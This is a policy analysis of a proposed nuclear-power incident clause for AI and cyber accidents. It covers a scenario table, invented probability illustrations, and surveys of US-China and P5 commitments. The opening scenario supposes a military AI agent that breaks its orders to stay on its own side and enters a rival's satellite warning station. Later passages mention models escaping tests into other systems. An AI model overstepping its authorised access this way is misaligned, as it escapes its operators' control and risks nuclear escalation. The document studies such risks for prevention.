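In an invented crisis, warships from two nuclear powers, A and B, are facing each other near a disputed island. Both sides have fired shots, but neither has threatened to use nuclear weapons. A's military has an AI agent that defends its supply network, with orders to trace and block intruders without leaving A's own computers. One night the agent catches an intruder and follows the trail to a contractor in B. It finds a working password there and uses it to enter a ground station that receives data from B's early-warning satellites.

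In the right-hand column of the table, A and B have an incident clause with four terms, also invented:

- Either side may ask about an unexplained event in its warning or command networks, and the other must answer within 15 minutes, if only to say "under investigation".
- A government that finds one of its systems in such a network without orders must stop it and say so within 30 minutes.
- No message counts as an admission of responsibility.
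- Technical staff from both sides review each incident within 30 days.

| Time | Without a clause | With a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | The agent enters the ground station. Neither government knows. | The same. |
| Minute 8 | B's technicians find an unknown program reading satellite data. B's radars show no missiles. B suspects A. | The same, but B's duty officer also asks A whether one of its systems is involved. |
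| Minute 12 | B stops relying on the station but leaves it running to watch the program. B's commanders wonder whether A is trying to blind them before a strike. | B takes the same steps and has the same fear, but expects an answer by minute 23. |
| Minute 20 | At A's cyber command, an automatic alert about unusual traffic waits in a queue. | A replies "under investigation". Its staff check every agent that is running. |
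| Minute 30 | B orders its mobile missiles out of their bases. | A finds the agent, stops it and tells B the exact time. |
| Minute 35 | A's satellites see the missiles move. A does not know why and raises its own alert. | B sees that the program stopped at the time A gave. B keeps its missiles ready but in their bases. |
| Minute 60 | B's leaders discuss bombing A's cyber headquarters. | The two leaders talk on the hotline and have some facts in common. |
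| Day 30 | Each government believes that the other was preparing for nuclear war. | Technicians compare records and look for the fault. |

B's fear at minute 12 is reasonable. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how the United States might reason in the same position. If Washington wrongly concluded during a conflict with Russia that its early-warning system was under cyberattack, it might think Moscow wanted to weaken American missile defences, which use early-warning data, before launching a nuclear strike. American policy at the time explicitly mentioned a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

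B's question at minute 8 is the most valuable event in the right-hand column. Until then, A did not know anything was wrong, and a duty that fell only on A would have had no effect until someone opened the alert in the queue. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement also requires the side that notices interference to notify the other, but it does not require the other side to answer.

Events might not follow the left-hand column, because B could call A on an ordinary hotline and governments have so far shown restraint over cyber intrusions. The timing in the right-hand column is optimistic, since A finds its agent 22 minutes after B's question. If A needed three hours, B would have only the words "under investigation" until then and might well move its missiles anyway.

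Automation on B's side could cause a further problem. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might act on its own in response to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. If B's software had broken into A's computers at minute 9, A would have received B's question while under attack from B. A clause forbidding automatic counterattacks from nuclear networks would prevent this, but a hotline alone would not.

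### How much a message is worth

Whether A's message should calm B depends on who else would send it. All the percentages in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

If A is preparing a nuclear attack in 1 per cent of crises like this one, then out of 10,000 such crises it is preparing one in 100 and not in the other 9,900. An attacker would probably want to get into B's warning network first, so B finds an intrusion in 90 per cent of the attack cases. It also finds one in 5 per cent of the others, because of spying or stray software. That makes 90 intrusions when A is preparing an attack and 495 when it is not. When B finds an intrusion, the chance that A is preparing an attack is therefore about 15 per cent, up from 1 per cent.

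A then sends a message saying that the intrusion was a mistake. Suppose a government that is not planning an attack sends such a message 60 per cent of the time, and an attacker sends it as a lie 20 per cent of the time. B would receive 297 messages from governments not planning an attack and 18 from attackers, so the chance of an attack falls to about 6 per cent.

| What B knows | Chance that A is preparing an attack |
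|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 1% |
| B has found an intrusion | 15% |
| A sends a message (innocent governments 60%, attackers 20%) | 6% |
| A sends no message (same percentages) | 27% |
| A sends a message (both equally often) | 15% |
| A sends a message (innocent governments 60%, attackers 5%) | 1.5% |

The clause is worth having only if innocent governments are much more likely to send the message than attackers are. An attacker loses nothing by sending a bare denial. But if the message must come with a visible end to the intrusion, an attacker who wants to blind B's satellites would have to give up its access just before needing it. The duty to stop the program therefore adds more credibility than any wording about good faith.

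Under the same percentages, the chance of an attack rises to 27 per cent if no message arrives, so a clause that innocent governments often fail to follow could make some crises worse. This is a good reason to let them reply "under investigation".

The same arithmetic shows why a non-interference pledge also needs a notification duty. If the pledge cut the rate of intrusions in harmless cases from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, B would have far fewer scares. But each remaining intrusion would be more alarming, because the chance that an attack was coming would be about 48 per cent. A credible message would lower that chance to about 23 per cent.

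Leaders would not know these percentages or calculate this way in a crisis. A message would also be less reassuring in a worse crisis. If B already put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent before it found the intrusion, the discovery would raise that to 67 per cent, and the message would lower it only to 40 per cent.

### Objections

An attacker could use the clause as cover: A might stage an accident in B's warning network, apologise, and strike while B's officers relaxed. The clause does not require B to relax, however, and a lie gains A little if B keeps its precautions in place. In the example, B kept its missiles ready and did not start relying on the ground station again just because A had explained the incident. A more serious worry is that officers who have received ten true messages may, out of habit, hardly look at the eleventh. Exercises that include a false message could help.

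The government at fault may also find out too late, as Anthropic did with some of its models' intrusions. An intrusion that nobody notices causes no immediate crisis, but if B discovers the code weeks later, during a crisis, A would find it very hard to explain. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither the United States nor China has good domestic systems for reporting AI incidents, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for those systems could take too long. That seems right for the channel, but a strict deadline would be premature until armed forces keep an up-to-date list of the agents they are running and can stop each one quickly. The regular audits that the Future of Life Institute recommends for AI in NC3 would also need to cover cyber tools.

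Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. By sending the message, A reveals that it has an agent capable of entering a warning network, and perhaps which password the agent used. If A was also deliberately spying on that network, B's technicians may find that operation while investigating the accident. A also learns from B's question what B can detect and how quickly. A short form limits the damage by covering times and results but not methods. But the details that would make the message believable are often the ones a cyber command most wants to keep secret, so governments would probably report only the accidents that the other side had already noticed. Even this would help in a crisis like the one above, which began because B had noticed the intrusion.

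An incident clause is more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Some officials may fear a flood of trivial reports, since hackers and automated scanners probe military networks constantly, but a trigger limited to warning and command networks would exclude nearly all of those probes. The American risk reduction centre also handled several New START notifications a day without difficulty, while few messages came over its cyber link. Because reports may be rare, Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges, so that staff stay in practice and an urgent message does not arrive on a line that nobody has used for a year.

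Finally, nobody can verify most of what has been proposed. The Future of Life Institute admits that inspectors can examine missiles and nuclear facilities but cannot see algorithms, and that transparency about algorithms may be utopian. The problem is smaller for notifications than for pledges. B can check A's message against its own records to see whether the program stopped when A said it did, although it cannot see what A intended. If A and B promise to stay out of each other's networks, B can only count the intrusions it detects, and skilled intruders try to avoid detection.

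## What have the five governments already agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

The five governments have never made a joint promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have said, in different combinations, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia appears to have made no such promise about AI. Only the United States and China have gone further, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has said whether it covers nuclear systems.

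### Promises that people will decide

Britain promised in its June 2022 policy on military AI to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. In a joint paper for the NPT Review Conference that August, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

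The word "informing" means that a person has to take part in the warning as well as the launch, because an officer who judges whether a missile alarm is real is informing the president's decision. But the three governments did not specify how large a role the person must have.

The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt this wording. It included the sentence in a February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed that November. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same statement as the three Western governments, saying it would be very welcome from the P5.

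The same sentence appeared in a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia, so the only endorsers among the five were governments that had already made the promise in 2022. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

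China first made a commitment of this kind when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' accounts, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrower than the Western one of 2022 because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it.

Donald Trump and Xi may have agreed on something broader in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reports. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch is surely a major military action.

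There is little public evidence for this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control at all times but does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

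| Date | Who | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for NPT members |
| September 2024 | About 60 countries, without China and Russia | The same | Non-binding summit document |
| November 2024 | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons | One sentence in each government's account |
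| November 2026 | China, US | Major military actions | Bessent's description of a conversation |

### How binding the promises are

None of these commitments is a treaty. A government that broke one would face embarrassment but no legal claim, and a new leader can drop a predecessor's promise without notifying anyone.

American law goes a little further, but it applies only to the United States. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the way the weapons function, the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The second covers one kind of cyber incident, since an intruder who could forge an order would defeat those checks. However, the provision only says what "should" happen. It creates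 no penalty and does not require anybody to tell another country about a failure.

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and House members from both parties introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from critical nuclear steps, but a later president can withdraw it.

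A domestic rule can still be more useful than a diplomatic one, because American officers, lawyers and congressional committees can examine American systems that foreign inspectors cannot. But China and Russia have to take the result on trust.

### Russia's position

The version of Russia's nuclear doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. This rule implies that a person decides, but it does not address what software may do before or after that decision.

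Russia has been more explicit in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which mostly concern conventional arms. In its papers there, it accepts that human control is an important limit on such weapons and that an operator, or a higher-level control system, should be able to intervene and switch them off. It also insists that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, and that direct control by a person should not be the only option. If Russia applied the same reasoning to nuclear forces, it could endorse a statement on human control without changing its practices.

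Russia's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", shows how broadly the term can be interpreted. The Soviet Union built it to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership activates it in a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the high command, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a bunker. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

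Russian officials could fairly say that people control Perimeter, since leaders switch it on and officers launch the missiles. An American critic could reply that a machine makes the most important judgement, which is whether a nuclear attack has taken place.

### The United Nations vote

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. More than 110 countries voted for it, but none of the five governments did. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

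A likely reason for the American vote is that nuclear-armed states do not want the General Assembly, where they have nine of 193 votes, to set standards for their command systems. The vote is hard to read as a rejection of human control, which the United States promised in 2022 and wrote into law in 2024. Russia has also long objected to new UN processes on military AI and prefers to keep the subject in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

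The vote is discouraging for an incident clause. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so supporting this one would have committed the five to very little. If they will not endorse a general expression of concern about AI in command systems, they will probably be even more reluctant to report actual failures in them. But they do not control the General Assembly, and a text they drafted among themselves might win their support, as their 2022 statement on nuclear war did.

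The NPT's 2026 Review Conference, which ended without a final document, produced no joint commitment on AI either.

### What human control leaves open

In 1983, an officer who trusted the warning system more than Stanislav Petrov did could have reported its false alarm as a real attack without breaking any of these promises, because people would still have made every decision.

The Biden–Xi sentence restricts AI the least. A government could let AI detect launches, choose targets, summarise intelligence and rank the possible responses, provided that a person made the final choice. The Western wording of 2022 also covers the information used to make that choice, but a government could meet it by having an officer approve the AI's assessment.

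Governments also have no shared definition of human control. Suppose three of them use the same AI warning program:

- In one country, officers must check every alarm against raw radar and satellite data before they pass it on.
- In another, an officer sees only the program's conclusion and has 90 seconds to reject it.
- In a third, leaders decide in advance that an alarm above a certain confidence level will put missiles on alert, and a person then gives the launch order.

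All three could claim that humans control the decision, even though the risk of a mistaken launch would differ greatly between them. Neighbours could not tell from the claim how much the risk differed.

The principle still has some value because it rules out the fully automatic launch system that people fear most and gives a president a public reason to refuse one. The Lima sentence also shows that China will make a specific nuclear commitment with the United States, which it had long avoided. But the principle cannot replace an incident clause, since a state that lost control of a cyber agent could still truthfully say that humans controlled all of its nuclear weapons.

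### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

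The US government had said beforehand that it did not expect the talks to produce an agreement, and they did not. The more serious failure was that no second round followed while Biden was in office. The two presidents agreed the Lima sentence six months after the talks, but there was no standing group of officials to develop it.

Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little, including about systems that have failed.

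The summit also produced a phrase that both governments now use, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* shows that the two governments meant something different. The White House called new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. For the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, stability meant open communication and lower risk, but also keeping competition within "proper limits". Beijing could therefore object to American chip controls as a breach of strategic stability, although they have nothing to do with nuclear forces.

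### The September 2026 agreement

The incident channel began as an American proposal, which Bessent put to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides left chip export controls, China's main complaint in Geneva, out of the discussion. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view on major dangers such as AI agents that escape control.

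These talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations between the two countries. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording leaves out the Geneva talks, or at least treats the trade talks as a fresh start.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still accepted the channel within a week of the American proposal. They announced it separately, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China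 and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

The passages on AI are nearly identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
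| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The difference in names seems partly to reflect Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese government did not use that term in its own text. This shows that the two governments can leave a meeting with different accounts of what they agreed, even on a single word. The word could also matter later. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in simple image-recognition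 software could argue that the software did not qualify.

The AI agreement is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, between cooperation against drugs and the lease of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. A separate paragraph after the list covers the two militaries, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" and to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China.

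Beijing listed AI incidents among the summit's civilian results and crisis communication among its military ones, and neither passage refers to the other. This placement is the best available clue to who would handle each issue, but an AI failure that led to a military crisis would fall under both.

### What has happened since

On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI through their intergovernmental dialogue and other frameworks, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Guo connected the talks to the new relationship of strategic stability, but also stressed the central role of the United Nations.

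The most detailed public agenda is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so China and the United States planned to deal with specific questions in November. The commentary proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It proposes that they then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.

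Those are the right questions for an incident clause, and the last is bolder than anything in the American proposals described earlier, which are voluntary. The commentary also gives a good reason to report incidents that end harmlessly, which is that neither country can learn how these failures develop without a record of cases. But the commentary is not an official Chinese position, and state media can suggest ideas that negotiators never propose.

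Bessent described a different mix of topics in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents and keeping human judgement in command of the technology. A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes.

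It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. That may be what the two governments meant by the next exchange. However, a caption on the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials in November. Nor has either announced that the incident channel is working or that the militaries have signed their memorandum.

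The next obvious date is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably take up much of that meeting, because the two sides still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

### Does the channel cover nuclear systems?

The published texts neither include nor exclude nuclear systems. "AI incidents" could mean a commercial model that helps criminals attack banks, a military drone that fails to follow its operators' commands, or a warning program that reports nonexistent missiles.

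The circumstances point to the first kind. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first dialogue. A trade negotiator would not have the clearance or authority to discuss a fault in China's missile-warning software. The examples that officials and commentators give are escaped agents and dangerous commercial models, and no defence official from either country has publicly explained the channel.

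Some nuclear incidents could still fall within it. If a model from an American company broke out of a test and entered a Chinese satellite ground station, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other companies' systems in 2026, this would be an AI incident by almost any definition. The model would be civilian, even though the station was military. The company would tell the US government, which could use the channel to tell Beijing.

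An agent belonging to US Cyber Command would be a harder case. The American official staffing the channel might never have heard of the operation, and the military might prefer to use its own crisis line or keep quiet. The planned memorandum between the militaries could cover this if it is not limited to ships and aircraft. The two governments could solve much of the problem by adding a short sentence to each document. One would have the AI channel pass on any incident that involves military networks, and the other would have the military channel accept questions about software.

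Nor has anyone publicly connected the channel to the new dialogue on nuclear risks among China, Russia and the United States.

### A model for all five, or a way around them?

The main argument for copying the US-China channel is how it came about. The P5 took twelve years to produce two editions of a glossary. The United States and China went from a proposal to an agreement within a week, because their leaders wanted a result for a summit and their negotiators left chips out of it. They also agreed to have a channel before they defined an incident. The P5 could likewise promise to answer one another's questions about unexplained events first, and have their experts work out definitions afterwards.

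The channel also addresses the most dangerous gap among the ten pairs of governments, the one between the United States and China. If it works, it will do more to prevent a misunderstanding over Taiwan than another joint statement by the five governments would.

It is too early to call the agreement a success. It came quickly partly because the two governments postponed the hard questions. They have given the channel two different names but published no rules for using it. The agreement also depends heavily on the relationship between the two presidents and on a trade negotiation that could collapse over tariffs. Bessent insists that competition over AI does not affect the agreement on human involvement, and there is a little evidence for this: Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two leaders still discussed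 AI safety. But China has suspended military talks over political disputes before, and one week is not much time to judge by.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the arrangement should lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have the central role, and the Yuyuan Tantian commentary calls for more countries to have a voice. Both governments could accept a nuclear incident clause among the five without giving up their positions, because it would be neither global regulation nor a UN process. They could also reject it over the number of countries involved, since Trump needs fewer and Xi wants more.

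A channel between the United States and China covers only one of the ten pairs among the five governments. Britain could not use it to explain a stray underwater drone to Russia, and France could not use it to find out why Chinese and American forces had suddenly gone on alert. Extending the channel to all five in its current form would also be awkward, because it grew out of a trade negotiation in which Britain, France and Russia had no part.

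It would be better to let the United States and China build their channel and to use the P5 talks to spread what they learn. The United States and Russia set a precedent in 2013 when they briefed the other three on New START. Washington and Beijing could likewise brief the others on their incident channel, including the form of the messages, who receives them and how often they test the line. The five could then adopt the same form for the other pairs and add the nuclear cases that the bilateral texts leave out. France could put such a briefing on the agenda while it chairs the talks, though the briefing would be of little use until the channel has rules.

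## Why do nuclear postures stand in the way?

An incident clause would not reduce warhead numbers, but it would require governments to give up things their nuclear forces rely on, such as access to a rival's networks and silence about their own faults. The P5 states also attach conditions to any nuclear talks, and most of these are unrelated to AI. Their current postures rule out a credible non-interference pledge and make a notification duty difficult, though the obstacles to notification are mostly political.

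### The United States

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to its main limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied.

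The next day Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, announced the end of "U.S. unilateral restraint" in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the thousands of shorter-range ones that New START left out, and deal with the growth of China's arsenal. In the meantime the United States would finish modernising its forces and might enlarge them.

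The US administration wants talks to include more countries than Russia. AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026) reports that on 23 February a senior official called bringing the matter to the P5 "the next logical, natural step", though only one possible format. A month later, according to Countryman's commentary for the European Leadership Network, DiNanno told Congress that the United States planned to engage Russia and China through the P5 process. Countryman saw no specific proposal behind this. In December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

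DiNanno wants arrangements that are "verifiable, enforceable". A promise to stay out of foreign command networks would fail this test because nobody could check it. Applied strictly, the test would also exclude a duty to notify, but Washington does not always apply it. Its planned AI incident channel with China has no means of verification or enforcement. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, also said in August that arms control must evolve beyond treaties, according to Defense Daily's *Colby*.

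Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that the official, Colby, worries less about a surprise mass attack than about a regional war in which one side misreads a military move as preparation for total attack. To reduce that risk, he wants to give the president more credible options for limited nuclear use. The administration is reviewing its guidance on nuclear use and will not write a new posture review.

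A limited strike stays limited only if the enemy can see that it is limited. Russian officers who see two missiles on radar might advise restraint, but if their screens go dark, they have to assume the worst. The United States therefore has a self-interested reason not to interfere with Russian and Chinese warning sensors. That reason applies less clearly to the networks that carry launch orders. American strategy includes targeting an adversary's nuclear forces, called counterforce, and cutting those forces off from their commanders would serve the same purpose.

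Missile defence creates a similar problem for Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of American air and missile defences. An adversary that could corrupt the early-warning data these defences rely on might get its missiles through. A non-interference pledge would require Russia and China to leave alone the sensors of a system meant to shoot down missiles like theirs.

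### Russia

Russia seems more willing to limit its nuclear weapons than to let foreigners inspect them. It suspended New START in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites. Putin later offered a year of mutual restraint, but without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, which Chatham House counts among its most valuable parts. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the treaty's main limits as long as the United States did. Its reluctance to allow inspections favours a notification duty over any measure that requires access.

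The political conditions are harder to meet. Since 2022 Russia has linked arms control to Western support for Ukraine and described it as a Western attempt to weaken Russia. Russian officials also expect Britain and France to join any new comprehensive agreement, because they regard the three NATO nuclear powers as a single alliance. This demand is awkward in talks about warhead numbers, but a P5 incident clause would satisfy it because both countries belong to the P5. Britain and France might want the clause to state that a duty to report accidents sets no precedent for counting their weapons.

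Russia has sent mixed signals about AI. Chatham House found that it had shown little interest in discussing new technologies among the P5. But on 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that negotiators from the three countries were working on safeguards for AI in nuclear command. They had reportedly turned to AI after setting aside Ukraine and the Korean peninsula. The leaders' joint declaration eight days later, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, covers UN reform, petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk but does not mention AI or cyber operations. The newspaper report relied on unnamed sources. The idea may have failed, or the three governments may have saved it for later.

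On the day after the summit, deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov saw no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks with Washington, with or without China. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the leaders' discussion might bring a detailed examination of the subject closer. He also called it rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing. This argument could bring AI and cyber operations onto the agenda, but Russia could also use it to make them part of a large package that takes years to negotiate.

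### China

China's official position, as Tianjiao Jiang describes it in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, is that it will never use nuclear weapons first and wants the other P5 states to sign a treaty promising the same. China's 2025 white paper on arms control presents its nuclear policy as unchanged and attributes the build-up to a fear that other states have weakened its ability to retaliate. China's arsenal is still about a sixth the size of the US stockpile, but DiNanno expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

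Secrecy helps protect a smaller nuclear force. If the United States knew where China's mobile missiles were and how their orders reached them, a first strike might leave China too few to retaliate. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal more with less risk. If a Chinese officer told another government that faulty software had cut contact with a missile brigade, he would expose the kind of weakness that Beijing's secrecy is meant to hide.

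China's no-first-use policy should make a non-interference pledge attractive to it, because a state that will not strike first needs a command network that still works after an attack. The policy also makes a false alarm less dangerous if leaders wait for proof of an attack before they retaliate. But according to Chatham House, Chinese officials have cited the policy as a reason not to hold stability talks, because they consider China's peaceful intent clear enough already. In an AI incident, an American officer who knows when China would use nuclear weapons still would not know why a Chinese program had just entered a satellite ground station.

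China's refusal to negotiate limits has softened slightly. On 6 February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and later that month called three-way talks unfair and unrealistic. In Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so Beijing may still be making that demand in private.

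China's refusal to accept weapons limits does not cover an incident clause, which limits no weapons. Jiang's account suggests a different obstacle. In his view, risk reduction cannot replace an agreement among the major nuclear powers on mutual vulnerability, in which each accepts that it cannot escape the other's retaliation. If Beijing made this agreement a precondition, the clause would have to wait until Washington publicly accepted that Golden Dome could not protect it from China. Jiang does not call it a precondition, and he expects China to become more active on arms control for AI and cyberspace.

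### France

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. Allies will be able to join French nuclear exercises. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that France was talking with ten countries about a plan to station nuclear-capable Rafale fighters across Europe, according to RIA Novosti's *Посольство России назвало безответственной ядерную политику Франции* (2026). Three weeks after France chaired the P5 meeting in New York, the Russian embassy in Paris told the agency that French nuclear policy was irresponsible.

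Forward deterrence would make an incident clause harder to write. If French nuclear aircraft operate from an ally's base, some of their communications will probably run through that country's networks. A pledge to leave "another party's" command systems alone might not protect those networks, because the host country would not be a party. A fault in the host's air-defence software could also look like a French move. Baklitskiy and Opatowski describe a 2023 meeting of experts who said the discussion should also include countries without nuclear weapons whose forces support nuclear missions, especially allies of a nuclear-armed state. France could perhaps solve this by agreeing to report incidents on its hosts' behalf.

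French diplomats are still among the keenest on new measures. The French analyst Emmanuelle Maitre wrote for the European Leadership Network in February that some P5 states considered any new measure impossible in present circumstances. Maitre wanted France to propose some anyway, because discussing them now could make them easier to adopt later.

### The United Kingdom

The British government confirmed on 30 January 2026 that it would keep its own nuclear weapons only on submarines. Britain is also acquiring American F-35A aircraft to take part in NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

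Because its submarine is hidden, Britain does not have to decide within minutes of an alarm whether to use its nuclear weapons or lose them, so it has time to ask Russia about a strange event. It would be much less willing to disclose a fault in its communications with the submarine, on which the whole force depends. It may be unclear who should report an incident involving the F-35As. The weapons in NATO's sharing arrangements are American, so an incident could involve a British aircraft, an American bomb and a network that several allies use.

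Britain's main difficulty is its reluctance to resume normal dealings with Russia, since a signing ceremony for a new agreement would look like a step towards that. A narrow duty to report accidents is easier to defend, particularly since Britain has had one with Moscow since 1977. It would also suit Britain's existing approach of encouraging nuclear-armed states to spell out the responsibilities that come with their weapons. Chatham House thinks this approach could eventually lead to a code of conduct.

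### Access, ambiguity and secrecy

All five P5 states have a military reason to want access to an opponent's command network. An intruder who could read launch orders would learn of a nuclear attack before any satellite detected a missile. During a conventional war, the same access could show whether the other side was preparing to use nuclear weapons. During a nuclear war, the intruder could use it to delay the other side's order to retaliate. Even a government with no intention of striking first would lose a valuable source of warning if it kept a non-interference pledge. Outsiders do not know how much access any of the five has, so they cannot easily estimate how much each would give up.

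Nuclear-armed states also deliberately keep their opponents uncertain. Baklitskiy and Opatowski note that some risk is inherent in nuclear weapons and essential to deterrence, because a government that fears a crisis could get out of hand has a reason to back down early. They distinguish strategic ambiguity, such as doubt about when a state would use nuclear weapons, from uncertainty about particular operations. Governments can reduce uncertainty about operations while keeping strategic ambiguity.

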